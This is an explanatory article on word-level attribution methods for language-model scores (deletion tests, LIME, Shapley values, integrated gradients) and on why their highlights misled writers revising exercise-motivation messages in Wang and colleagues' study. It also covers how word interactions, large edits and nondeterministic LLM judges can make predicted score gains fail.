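# Why word-level explanations of a language model's score can mislead people who edit their text

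## What is a word-level explanation, and when does it become advice?

A language model can give a text a score, a single number that may be a predicted grade or the probability that the text belongs to some class. In a toxicity filter, for example, the model scores each comment by its probability of being abusive, and the website hides comments that score too high.

Schools and universities are trying the same thing on essays. *An Early Review of Generative Language Models in Automated Writing Evaluation* (He, 2025) covers 29 studies of essay scoring and 14 of machine-written feedback. It concludes that the models can approximate human marks, but that fairness and validity are still largely unexamined. However, Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on researchers who think the marks are not a reliable guide to how a student is doing.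 After a year of AI judging at their own assessment company, Christodoulou and Wheadon were still asking what the AI does when it judges writing (*The black box of AI assessment*, 2026).

Wang, Venkatesh and Lim (2021), in *Interpretable Directed Diversity*, built a smaller tool that also gives scores, for people who write short messages encouraging others to exercise. They trained a small neural network on 815 messages that 150 people had rated. The score is the network's estimate, from 0 to 100%, of the probability that a message is highly motivating. It is rough, ranking a message from the better-rated half above one from the other half about 72% of the time.

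A writer whose message scores 40 out of 100 will want to know which words lowered the score. A word-level explanation gives each word a number, called its attribution, for how much it raised or lowered the score of that particular text. Tools usually show attributions as coloured highlights, with darker colours for larger numbers.

### Four ways to put a number on a word

In the formulas below, f(x) is the score of a text x with n words, and a_i is the attribution of word number i.

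The simplest method is the deletion test, also known as ablation or leave-one-out. Remove one word, score what is left, and subtract:

a_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

This test measures how the score changes when one word is removed and every other word stays the same. A negative result means that the text scores higher without the word. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) reports a version of this test on small neural networks that sorted film reviews by sentiment. It measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, and some words had strongly negative results. In a favourable review that told readers to "skip work to see it", the word "skip" got −0.83, which means that the network found the correct label more likely without it.

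LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) deletes many words at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. The software makes a large number of copies of the text, often thousands, each with a random selection of words missing, and scores them all. Each copy z gets a weight π(z), larger for copies closer to the original. The software then fits a linear model to the scores. With z_i equal to 1 if copy z contains word i and 0 if it does not, the attributions are the values of a_1 to a_n that make this sum as small as possible:

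Σ over copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − a_0 − a_1 z_1 − … − a_n z_n)²

LIME assigns each word a fixed amount, chosen so that the amounts best reproduce the model's scores for copies of the text with some words removed. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if the model is highly non-linear even close to the text. They suggested estimating how well the linear model fits and showing the user that estimate too.

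Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the basis of a popular family of tools called SHAP. Imagine building the text up from nothing, one word at a time in random order, and noting how far the score moves when word i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders. Written as a sum over every subset S of the other words, it is

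a_i = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

where |S| is the number of words in S and v(S) is the score when the model has only those words to go on. This is the answer to "how much does the word add, on average, across all partial versions of the text?" A 20-word message has about a million partial versions, so tools work from a sample. They also need some way to represent a missing word. Lundberg and Lee average over what might have stood in its place, while Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, note that people usually just put in a blank filler token.

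Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deletes nothing. Inside the network each word is a list of numbers, and the gradient is the slope of the score with respect to each of them: how fast the score moves when that number changes a little. The slope at the finished text can mislead. Take a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is not still 0. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore start from a baseline b, which for text is normally all zeros, move in a straight line to the real input x, and add up the slopes along the way:

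a_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫ from α = 0 to 1 of ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

Here x_i is a single number in a word's list, and the tool combines the results for the whole list, for instance by adding them. In practice 20 to 300 steps along the line are usually enough. The combined result is roughly how much of the change in score comes through this word as the whole text fades in from blank. Nobody could write the half-faded texts in between, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that even the all-zero starting point is not a valid input for a text model.

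All of this work dates from 2017 or earlier, but researchers still use and refine it. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) covers software that applies gradient methods to text generators, *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) uses Shapley values, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) refines integrated gradients.

Different methods can explain the same score differently. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, whose values are 1 and 3 and whose baselines are both 0. Integrated gradients assign the whole score of 1 to the first input, while Shapley values assign half to each. A deletion test would assign 1 to each, since removing either input brings the score to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who compare the first two methods, think it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen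 Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) traces such differences to how each method divides interactions among the inputs. An interaction is the part of the inputs' joint effect that remains after subtracting their separate effects.

### A score for which the highlights can be trusted

Most of the disagreement goes away if there are no interactions between words. The score is then additive, meaning that each word contributes a fixed amount whatever the other words are. For example, suppose a model starts from 50 points, subtracts 6 for "just", adds 10 for "walk" and adds 4 for "daily". The message "Just walk daily" scores 58.

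Without "just" it scores 64, so the deletion test gives "just" 58 − 64 = −6. The Shapley value is −6 as well, because the word costs 6 points no matter which words are already there. LIME finds a linear model that fits every copy perfectly, provided it may keep all three words, and the weight on "just" is −6. For integrated gradients, picture a dial for each word that runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The slope for "just" is −6 all along the line. And with these numbers a writer can work out the result of any deletion in advance:

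| Words deleted | Change predicted from the attributions | Score of what is left |
|---|---|---|
| just | +6 | 64 |
| walk | −10 | 48 |
| daily | −4 | 54 |
| just, walk | +6 − 10 = −4 | 54 |
| just, daily | +6 − 4 = +2 | 60 |
| walk, daily | −10 − 4 = −14 | 44 |
| all three | +6 − 10 − 4 = −8 | 50 |

Every row is correct. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that this holds for linear models in general. On a linear model, the deletion test and several gradient methods give identical numbers, and these add up to the true change for any set of deletions.

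The example measures each word against its absence, but SHAP normally measures against an average text. For a linear model, Lundberg and Lee's formula is then the word's weight times the difference between its value here and its average value. If half of all messages contain "just", its attribution is −6 × (1 − 0.5) = −3, which has the right sign but is only half the 6 points gained by deleting the word. LIME can also get the size wrong. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that, for linear models of TF-IDF features (word counts that give rare words more weight), LIME's default settings return about 1.36 times each word's own contribution to the score. That is fine for ranking words but less suitable for someone who reads the numbers as points to gain.

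### Describing a score and predicting an edit

"This word lowered the score" is a claim about the existing text, while "change this word and the score will rise" is a prediction about a text that nobody has written yet. Marasović's lecture slides, *A Quick Tour of NLP Explainability*, list these early on as separate questions: "Why is this input assigned this answer?" and "How to change the answer?" But the slides also loosely define a word's importance as how much the prediction moves "if you change or remove" it. That definition begins to blur the distinction between the two questions, and it also groups changing a word with removing it, though these are different edits.

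Suppose the writer of the additive message sees that "just" contributes −6 and replaces it with "simply", which contributes −9. The score falls from 58 to 55. The attribution was still correct, because deleting "just" would have raised the score by 6, as predicted. But the attributions cover only the three words in the original message, and the effect of a replacement also depends on the new word's contribution.

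*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with a curve. Let the score be f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population. The average score is then 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value of x is +2, a large positive influence. The score peaks at x = 1, so raising x further would lower it, but the person might reasonably conclude from the +2 that it would help. They wanted to compare their score with one they could reach, but the Shapley value compares it with the average.

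Kumar and colleagues add that the effect of any one change is only one of the many differences that a Shapley value averages. Deleting word i from the full text corresponds to the subset S that contains all the other words, which the formula gives a weight of 1/n. In a 20-word message, the one deletion of word i that the writer could actually make therefore has only 5% of the weight in that word's Shapley value.

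The deletion test gives better evidence about editing, because someone has made the edit and scored the result. The documentation for ELI5, a software library for explaining models, recommends checking highlights this way, by removing the highlighted words and scoring the text again. In its example, a post about kidney stones, the medical class gets a probability of 0.376 after the deletion, behind 0.414 for a Christian discussion group. This is good evidence that the words affected the classifier's output, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone reworded the post. Even a correct deletion result holds only while the rest of the text stays the same, because in a real language model other edits can shrink or reverse a word's effect.

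### What a red word suggests

Colour makes it easy to mistake a word-level explanation for advice, and there is no standard colour code. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a model that diagnoses flu, green marks the symptoms that support the diagnosis and red marks the evidence against it. Sundararajan and colleagues used red for words that raised a question classifier's score. Both sets of highlights were meant for people inspecting a model. If highlights appear in an editable box and the reader is asked to get a better score, a red word looks a lot like a teacher's correction.

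People do edit the words that an explanation highlights. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) showed participants hotel reviews that a classifier had labelled genuine or fake, and asked them to edit the reviews to lower the classifier's confidence. The classifiers were a logistic regression and BERT, a small language model by present standards. Over 40% of all edits fell on highlighted words. How much the highlighting influenced people depends on how much of each review was highlighted, but that is a lot of edits for a display that only describes the text as it stands.

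Wang and colleagues explicitly presented their word-level explanations as advice. In the diagram of their method, red marks a "word that should be changed to increase score". The tool recommended these changes based on the effect of deleting each word, a test they chose because LIME, Shapley values and gradients were too slow for live feedback. They also shifted all the attributions to be negative, to make them "more actionable". On the three-word message, a shift that just brings the highest value down to zero would turn −6, +10 and +4 into −16, 0 and −6. "Daily", originally +4, would then be red, and a writer who deleted it would lower the score by 4 points.

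## What happened when writers followed word-level advice?

Wang and colleagues tested their tool on people writing messages to encourage exercise. Each writer got a short phrase for inspiration, such as "physical activity benefit", and wrote one to three sentences. The tool scored the message, coloured some of its words red and, in some versions, suggested replacements. The writer then revised the message twice, each time with feedback on the latest attempt.

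Overall, the writers found the highlights useful. But some of them saw their score fall after following the advice, and people who saw explanations did not write more motivating messages than people who saw only the scores.

### Two scores for each message

When people are paid to write messages encouraging exercise, many of them write similar ones. Wang and colleagues therefore scored each message for quality (how motivating it is) and diversity (how much it differs from what other people have already written).

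The quality network was trained on messages that 250 people wrote for *Directed Diversity* (2021), an earlier project by some of the same researchers. That project chose prompts to steer writers away from one another's ideas. On average, four or five people rated each message from −3 (very demotivating) to +3 (very motivating). A message counted as highly motivating if its rating was above the median of 1.17. This division is blunt, since "Your dog would love to go on a walk with you each day!", rated 1.00, went into the lower class along with a message about athletes rated −0.17.

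To score a new message, the software passes it through the Universal Sentence Encoder, a language model from 2018. The encoder turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A two-layer neural network takes the embedding and the length of the message and outputs the quality score. Its 72% success at ranking messages is an AUC of 0.717, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The network receives a summary of the whole sentence rather than individual words, so the only way to assign a number to a single word is to change the sentence and score it again.

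The diversity score is calculated without human ratings. Each existing message is represented as a point in space, positioned by its embedding, and the shortest possible set of links joins all the points. The score is how much the total length of the links grows when a new message is added. In the main study, the collection began with 50 old messages and grew as participants submitted theirs. A sentence could therefore lose diversity points just because someone else had submitted something similar in the meantime.

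### Why a helpful word could be red

After shifting the deletion-test results below zero, the software coloured the three lowest words red, skipping words such as "the" and "to".

The shift had a sensible purpose, which was to show people revising a message what they could improve. It keeps the words' ranking, so the most harmful word still gets the darkest red. But it removes the zero point that separates harmful words from helpful ones, so the tool colours three words red even if every word in the message helps.

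The shift also inflates the numbers. When a writer moved the mouse over a red word, a pop-up showed its "Importance", and the tutorial explained that a higher importance meant a larger increase "you may gain by revising this word". If the pop-up shows the shifted values, as the algorithm implies, "daily" in "Just walk daily" would have an importance of 6. The writer would then see a possible gain of 6 points for revising a word whose removal lowers the score by 4 points.

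A writer who took these numbers as predictions was reading the display as the tutorial and quiz presented it. The tutorial told people to consider the highlighted words first. The quiz then asked why the tool had highlighted three words, and every specific answer choice was about "the revision priority" for one of the two scores.

The paper's screenshots show how loosely a word's importance is tied to what a writer can gain by replacing it. In one, a message ends with "reduce sitting time", and the pop-up gives "time" an importance of 4% for diversity. Of the three replacements listed underneath, "musical time" is projected to add 1 point of diversity, while "dreamlining" and "playing game" are projected to add none.

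### Making the numbers add up

The tool could also compare two versions of a message. It gave a number to each word that differed between them, meant to show whether that edit helped or did harm. Wang and colleagues call these numbers contrastive attributions. For an inserted word, the software deleted the word from the newer version and recorded the change in score. For a deleted word, it put the word back and recorded the change. The comparison ignored word order.

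In one example, a writer replaced "Let's go for some exercise" with "Let's walk more and reduce sitting time", and the diversity score rose by 16 points. The tool attributed the rise to adding "walk", "sitting" and "time" and removing "exercise". It marked "reduce" as harmful, at −3%.

Results like these usually don't add up to the total change in score, because each one measures an edit with all the others in place. The software makes them add up by rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, then shifting them all by the same amount so that their sum equals the total change.

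This can reverse a sign. Suppose a message scores 50, and the writer inserts two words that bring it down to 48. Without the first word the new version would score 44, and without the second it would score 45. So each word is worth keeping as long as the other is there:

| | First word | Second word | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of deletion test | 48 − 44 = +4 | 48 − 45 = +3 | +7 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
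| Moved down by 1.5 each | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |

Both words are now red. A writer who deletes one of them to restore the score will lower it further, to 44 or 45. The score returns to 50 only if the writer deletes both.

The final numbers in this example happen to be the Shapley values of the two insertions, and they reasonably explain how the score got from 50 to 48. But they don't predict what the next edit will do, and a writer with one revision left would probably want to know that. With other numbers, the rescaling would also distort the sizes. For example, two insertions with results of +14 and +3 would also end up 1 point apart.

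### "Desirable" and "desired"

Counterfactual suggestions gave writers more information, because the software scored each edit before suggesting it. It took a red word and looked up related words in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday associations between words and concepts. It left out some kinds of relation, including synonyms, as less actionable. It then replaced the red word in the message with each related word and scored the result. If the gain was large enough, and the new word was not too far in meaning from the existing messages, the pop-up listed the word along with the projected change in both scores.

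Before the main study, Wang and colleagues asked 15 students, aged 21 to 33, to say what they were thinking as they used the tool. The students tried five versions of the feedback in sessions of 40 to 50 minutes, held by audio call with their screens recorded. They typically looked at the scores first, then at the red words, and then at the suggestions, to see which would raise both scores the most.

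One writer, P13, had used the word "wanted". The tool suggested "desirable" and projected that this would raise the quality score by 5 points. She wrote "desired" instead, and the score fell by 2 points, which confused her.

The software had scored P13's message with "desirable" in it, but she submitted a different version, which the software had not tested. Her version scored 7 points below the projection, so the result doesn't show that the projection itself was wrong. Her choice was natural, since "desirable" is an adjective and may not have fitted where she had "wanted". The interface also displayed a reminder that writers could use their own terms instead of the suggested ones. That is good writing advice, but the projected gain applies only to the suggested term.

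The incident can be explained without any interaction between words. Even in an additive score, "desirable" could be worth 5 points more than "wanted" and "desired" 2 points less. P13 assumed that two words with a common root would have about the same effect. People often assume this when they take an editor's advice, and they are usually right, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for a small neural network trained on 815 messages.

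P12 similarly tried a suggestion but "wasn't sure why the score decreased". This case is harder to explain because P12 seems to have used the suggested word itself. Perhaps P12 changed something else in the same revision. Or the suggestion may have raised one score and lowered the other, because at that stage the tool still listed words with low or negative projections. In the main study, P32 reported that changing words to raise the score left it close to where it had been.

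Wang and colleagues attribute errors like P13's to "the high dimensionality of language modeling". This is partly plausible, since a sentence can move in many directions in the encoder's space and a small change of wording may move it in an unexpected one. They also note that the deletion test is an approximation and that they did not calculate Shapley values. But Shapley values would not have helped P13, because they would have given a different number for "wanted" and no information about "desired".

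Their discussion section has a more convincing explanation. The encoder models whole sentences, but the explanations were about individual words, so writers fixated on one word at a time and lost sight of phrases and ideas. Several of the students' revisions fit this description. P8 started from the phrase "right to take care" and wrote that you are responsible for taking care of your own health. She then focused on the low-scoring word "responsible" and ended up with "You are in control of your own health". This raised the diversity score from 55% to 56% but removed the word "care", which was the point of the prompt. P1 and P4 wrote friendly messages like "Let's go and exercise" when they had no feedback, but neutral, formal ones when they did.

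In the worst case, the tool suggested that P11 replace "organic" with "arsenic trichloride", which is highly toxic, and projected a gain of 1 point in diversity and 4 in motivation. She took the suggestion and also changed the next word, so "organic supplements" became "arsenic trichloride vitamins". The tool had tested only the first change, but testing both would have shown only their effect on the score. Even a correct prediction of the score is only as useful as the score itself, and this network had been trained on a few hundred messages about exercise, which were unlikely to teach it to give a poison a lower score.

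Writers sometimes did well when they used the suggestions loosely. On another message, the tool suggested replacing "exercise" with "skate" or "release energy", and P11 came up with "swimming", a good idea for an exercise message. She got it by treating the suggestions as a starting point and ignoring the projected scores.

### More diverse messages, but no better ones

For the main study, Wang and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Of the 104 who started, 70 passed an English test and finished. The study compared six feedback conditions. One gave no feedback, another gave only the two scores, and the other four added attributions to the scores, either alone or with comparisons, suggestions or both. Each person worked under two conditions and wrote two messages in each, taking three attempts per message. This produced 280 finished messages,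 or about 47 per condition.

In two further studies, 174 other people rated messages. In the first, they rated 278 of the messages on how motivating, informative and helpful they were, with about five ratings per message. In the second, they rated how different the two messages were in 800 pairs, each containing an older message.

Quality scores rose as people revised, but the explanations did not clearly add to the gain. The gain differed between versions of the feedback at p = .036, which is weak evidence in a study with this many comparisons. Human raters found 72.6% of the new messages motivating, with no significant difference between versions. The raters agreed with one another only moderately (a correlation of 0.47 for motivation), so the study could have missed a small improvement, though probably not a large one.

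Diversity improved, though less clearly than the paper's abstract suggests. The diversity scores of individual messages did not rise from one attempt to the next. The gains appeared in whole collections of messages. The researchers measured the diversity of these collections in three ways, and the version with attributions and comparisons generally scored highest. Adding suggestions did not help. The version with attributions and suggestions but no comparisons scored lowest on one measure and fairly high on another.

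The raters' judgements also suggest a modest effect. When raters decided in under 25 seconds, they saw no extra difference in the messages from people who had all three kinds of explanation. Those messages stood out only in the slower judgements, about a quarter of the total, and only after the researchers controlled for how long each judgement took.

The explanations helped with diversity but not with quality, even though 56.5% of people said they had put the motivating score first and only 12.6% said the same of the diversity score. Wang and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The tool served two goals at once, and people told to work only on quality might have improved it, but with more repetition. Some writers may have trusted their own judgement about what is motivating. The quality network may have been too crude. The mismatch between a model of whole sentences and explanations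 of individual words may also have contributed.

The two goals sometimes conflicted. In the "reduce sitting time" example, diversity went from 37% to 54% to 53% over the three attempts, while the motivating score went from 47% to 41% to 46%. The tool showed highlights for only one score at a time, so a writer working through the red words for diversity could not see from the colours that an edit might lower quality.

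Another, simpler reason is probably that a highlight is much easier to follow when the goal is to be different. One of the 15 students, P3, wondered why "exercise" was red when it was the main word of the message. It was red because everybody else had used it too. Replacing a word like that with almost anything makes the message less like the others, so it hardly matters which replacement the writer picks. P41 in the main study liked the feedback because it prevented "overusing common phrases". Improving quality is harder, because a writer who knows that "wanted" is a weak word still has to find a stronger one, and the highlight doesn't help with that.

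Wang and colleagues say that incidents like P13's may harm the user's experience but that the feedback was useful in aggregate. That is a fair summary for diversity, but the later studies found no benefit to quality, the score that fell in P13's case, that would make up for such errors. The results also don't show how common the errors are. The main study compared the groups' opinions, working times and message scores, and these comparisons don't show whether a particular edit had the effect that the pop-up projected. At least two of the 15 students who thought aloud in interviews followed advice and saw a score fall, but nobody counted how often this happened.

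### What the researchers changed, and what they proposed

Between the interviews and the main study, Wang and colleagues cut the number of highlighted words per message from about six to three, because students found it tedious to keep track of them. They also removed suggestions that were too distant in meaning or would not raise either score. One student, for example, was offered "kids" in place of "play", for a gain of zero on both scores. Finally, they showed the comparison with an earlier attempt by default, because students had found it useful but kept forgetting to switch it on.

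These are sensible improvements to the interface, but they would not have helped P13. "Desirable" had a positive projection, so it would have passed the first filter, and writers could still type a related word with no projection at all. A suggestion could also still lower one score as long as it raised the other. Comparison by default does help, because a writer who sees that the last edit did harm can undo it. But the writer finds out only after submitting the revision, and the numbers on individual words are rescaled as described above.

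Participants in the main study also complained about the suggestions. P28 said that they made the phrase "a lot worse, non grammatically correct, and just wrong". P70 found some of them unrelated "to the prompt or even fitness itself". Participants rated the suggestions less useful and harder to use than the other features, although the suggestions were the only part of the feedback that came with a tested replacement.

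Much of the bad grammar arose because the software reduced each highlighted word to its dictionary form before looking for related words, then suggested whatever ConceptNet returned. Wang and colleagues propose converting each suggestion to the grammatical form of the word it replaces. This proposal bears most directly on P13's case, because a writer who gets a word that fits has less reason to alter it. But the software has to convert the word before it scores the message. If it scores "desirable", converts it to "desired" and then displays the first score, it will repeat P13's mistake. Feedback on a message of 20 to 40 words took only 3 to 4 seconds, so the software could also have let writers check a word of their own before submitting it.

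Other proposals address writers' fixation on single words. The tool could highlight several associated words together, show the explanation as a network of related ideas, or name a concept that the message lacks. The researchers also considered generating whole alternative sentences, but expected these to be strange or ungrammatical and to need human editing. That was a reasonable worry with the generators of the time. Current language models write fluent sentences, but a fluent sentence can lower a score just as easily as a clumsy one. After the arsenic incident, the researchers added that suggestions need a safety filter. They also proposed a reminder for writers who drift away from the prompt.

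Comparing drafts can also cause problems. *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* (2025) describes a later tool that gives students feedback on how their text develops from draft to draft. Ten of its users, or 56%, were uneasy that it kept highlighting mistakes they had already fixed. P13 had a different problem, a predicted gain that did not appear, but in both cases the highlights did not match the current text.

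*iRULER* (2026), another tool for revising texts, uses a rubric instead of the older tool's coloured words. A large language model marks the text on each criterion and justifies each mark in writing. The overall score, from 0 to 100, is a weighted sum of those marks. In one example, a text gets a 3 each for clarity, engagement and brand alignment but a 2 for creativity, so the writer learns to work on creativity and why its mark is low. After revising, the writer can click a button to have the whole text assessed again and see whether the changes helped.

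## How can an edit that was predicted to raise a score lower it?

P13's score fell after she typed a word that the tool had not scored. A score can also fall when a writer does exactly what the explanation seemed to recommend. The explanation may have been accurate only for a different or smaller edit, or for the text before some other change. If a large language model assigns the score, the fall may be unrelated to the edit.

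### Testing one edit and making another

A replacement amounts to taking the old word out and putting the new one in:

effect of replacement = (score without the word − old score) + (new score − score without the word)

In "Just walk daily", the additive message from earlier, removing "just" raised the score by 6 points and adding "simply" lowered it by 9. The deletion test measures only the effect of the removal. A writer who expects to gain at least 6 points assumes that the new word will be no worse than no word. This is often true, but the deletion test provides no evidence for it.

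Deleting a word can also break the sentence. Without "enjoy", "Walk to work and enjoy the fresh air" becomes "Walk to work and the fresh air", so the test measures the damage to the grammar along with the loss of the word. A dull verb could therefore look valuable, and the writer would keep it even if a livelier one would have raised the score.

Even replacing a word with a near-synonym can lower one score while raising another. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) examines scores that estimate how much of an AI-assisted article came from a person, based on how predictable a language model finds the words. Replacing up to two words near the end of an article with rarer synonyms lowered the score that takes the person's prompt into account. The same edits raised an estimate based on the article alone in 58 or 59 of 60 articles, depending on how the researchers picked the words.

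### Taking too large a step

Some methods rely on the slope of the score at the current text. Let x run from 0 (the old word) to 1 (the new word), and let the change in the score be

f(x) = x − 2x²

The slope is 1 − 4x, which is +1 at x = 0, so the predicted gain for the whole replacement is 1. The score actually rises only until x = 0.25, where the gain is 0.125. The gain falls back to 0 at x = 0.5, and the whole replacement, at x = 1, lowers the score by 1.

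The slope was correct for a very small step, but the writer can't make a change that small. The network represents words as lists of numbers, so it can process a point a quarter of the way from "good" to "superb", but there is usually no word at that point.

Adding up the slopes all the way from the old word to the new one gives the right answer, −1, but this requires knowing the new word. Integrated gradients normally add up slopes from a blank text to the current draft, so they don't cover the change from the current draft to the next one, which is what the writer wants to know about.

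The size of a change matters for features of a whole text too. *Leveraging Quality Prediction Models for Automatic Writing Feedback* (Nilforoshan and Wu, 2018) uses models that predict quality to generate feedback on Amazon reviews and Airbnb host profiles. In its simplified example, a model classifies a document with length 10 and emotion level 30 as low quality. Lowering the emotion by 20 moves the document into the high-quality class with 95% confidence. Lowering the emotion by 15 and increasing the length by 10 also works, with 75% confidence. "Use less emotion" is incomplete advice because the writer needs to know how much less, and that depends on the length.

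### Two good edits that do not go together

Suppose a writer is considering two ways to improve "Go for a walk". Edit A adds "every day" and edit B adds "daily". The scores are invented:

| Version | Message | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | Go for a walk | 50 |
| A alone | Go for a walk every day | 60 |
| B alone | Go for a daily walk | 58 |
| Both | Go for a daily walk every day | 54 |

A adds 10 points to the original message and B adds 8. If the score were additive, the message with both edits would score 50 + 10 + 8 = 68. It actually scores 54, because the second edit repeats what the first one already said. The difference is the interaction:

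interaction = f(both) − f(A alone) − f(B alone) + f(no edit) = 54 − 60 − 58 + 50 = −14

By the same formula, A's effect once B is in place is its effect on the original message plus the interaction, or 10 − 14 = −4 points. An edit's effect changes sign when the interaction has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude. If the interaction had been −6, A would still have added 4 points.

Chen and colleagues use this double difference to find words that belong together. They average it over different versions of the surrounding text because a third phrase can change how two phrases interact.

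Shapley values split the interaction equally between the two edits. A adds 10 points if it comes first and takes away 4 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is (10 − 4) / 2 = +3. B's value is (8 − 6) / 2 = +1. The two values add up to 4, which is the rise from 50 to 54. A display that explained this rise would mark both edits as helpful.

But undoing A in the final text raises the score to 58, a gain of 4 points, and undoing B raises it to 60, a gain of 6. A's Shapley value of +3 is the correct average of its effects over the two orders in which the edits can be made. Once both edits are in the text, however, the effect of undoing A depends only on the order in which A comes last, and in that order A lowered the score by 4 points.

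Deletion tests on the final text would get both of these right, with −4 for "every day" and −6 for "daily", but they would mislead a writer who deleted both. The attributions add up to a predicted gain of 10 points, to 64, but the score goes back to 50. The prediction is off by 14 points, as before.

There is some evidence that repetition works this way in a real scoring system. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that duplicating the text of a response tended to lower its score from a system based on a large language model. The second copy was no worse than the first, but it added nothing new. Rephrasing the scenario from the question made responses 77% longer on average and left the mean score practically unchanged.

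Interactions can also be positive. Nilforoshan and Wu give the example of two features, length and use of nouns, that raise quality only when both are high. A writer who tested them one at a time would underestimate both and might abandon a good revision halfway through.

### Why a curve is not enough

It is tempting to blame surprising drops on the model being non-linear, but many non-linear models could never produce one. A classifier often adds up evidence on a scale called log odds and then converts the total, s, into a probability with an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid:

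p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose each of two words adds 2 to s, whatever the other words are, and the text starts at s = 0. The probability goes from 50% to 88% with one word and to 98% with both, so the first word adds 38 percentage points and the second adds only 10. Adding 38 points for each word would predict 126%, which is impossible.

The interaction, measured in points of probability, is 98 − 88 − 88 + 50 = −28. That is twice the size of the interaction in the "daily walk" example, but neither word ever lowers the probability. The sigmoid always rises, so anything that increases s also increases p. The context can shrink a word's effect on p almost to nothing, but it can't reverse it. It also can't reverse the effect of replacing one given word with another, because that always changes s by the difference between the two words' weights.

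The same edit can help in one text and hurt in another only if the words interact before the curve, so that the amount a word adds to s depends on its neighbours, or if the curve turns downwards. For example, suppose a model counts enthusiastic words and gives a message 50 points for none, 60 for one and 54 for two, because the second makes it sound pushy. The count is additive, but the second enthusiastic word lowers the score. A writer who sees only the scores can't tell which of the two has happened, because both produce an interaction in the final score.

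### Where the interactions come from

Any model that reads ordinary language well needs interactions between words. Replacing "bad" with "good" makes "The film was bad" positive but turns "The film was not bad" into a complaint. In an additive score, this replacement would have to raise the score of both sentences or lower both. Idioms cause similar trouble, since "for good" means "permanently" in "give up running for good". With sarcasm, the context that reverses a word's meaning may be in another sentence, as in "Great. The train is two hours late."

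Chen and colleagues give the example of a short review, "a waste of good performance", which a sentiment classifier correctly labelled negative. A word-level explanation picked out "waste" but couldn't show the role of "good". In their own method, the phrase "waste of good" had the largest effect. Word-level advice can fail on a sentence like this one even when the model handles the sentence correctly.

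Most current language models are transformers, and their structure makes interactions hard to avoid. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. For each token, an attention layer then gives a weight to every token it can draw on and outputs the weighted average of those tokens' lists. The weights add up to 1.

If a score is an average of word values rather than a sum, adding a word with a positive value can lower it. Suppose that each word has a fixed value and that all the weights are equal. Adding a word worth 1 raises the score of a one-word text from 0 to 0.5 if the existing word is worth 0, but lowers it from 3 to 2 if the existing word is worth 3. In a real transformer the weights also depend on the words, so a new word can shift weight from one existing word to another.

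In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved that no choice of settings can make a transformer with a single attention layer additive, apart from trivial cases such as a score that never changes. Suppose a text is one word repeated several times. An additive score adds the word's value again with each repetition, so it has to change unless that value is zero. But the lists that the attention layer averages are all identical, so the average and the score stay the same however many times the word is repeated.

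The result extends to transformers with several layers. The proof leaves out word positions, so Leemann and colleagues also ran experiments on practical models. With BERT trained on film reviews, the log odds for two passages joined together were not the sum of the log odds for the separate passages. Log odds are measured before the sigmoid, so the sigmoid did not cause the difference. Their result rules out exact additivity in these networks, but it doesn't show how often the interactions are large enough to reverse the sign of a predicted change. A transformer could still be close to additive for small edits to a particular text.

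After each attention layer, a transformer passes every token's list through further layers that are not linear. One common kind of unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Suppose the unit's output is the larger of 0 and (a + b − 1), where a is 1 if "not" is present, b is 1 if "good" is present, and both are 0 otherwise. The output is then 1 only if both words are there. If the score is 50 + 20b − 30 × (the unit's output), the results are:

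| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Without "good" | 50 | 50 |
| With "good" | 70 | 40 |

"Good" adds 20 points in one column and subtracts 10 in the other, and a single unit can produce this reversal. Large models have many units in stacked layers, so a word's effect can depend on combinations that no one has looked for.

### When the score moves by itself

A small network like the one Wang and colleagues trained normally gives the same text the same score every time, but a large language model instructed to score text, known as a judge, can give it different scores. The judge draws each token of its answer at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the judge should always pick the most likely token. Even then, results can differ between runs, partly because the company hosting the model processes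 requests in batches.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark 60 scripts six times each at temperature 0. Each script contained five short physics essays. No script got the same total every time. The standard deviation for a script was about 3 marks out of 100, and some scripts varied by as much as 15. On structured questions with low mark totals, about 90% of answers got the same mark in all five runs.

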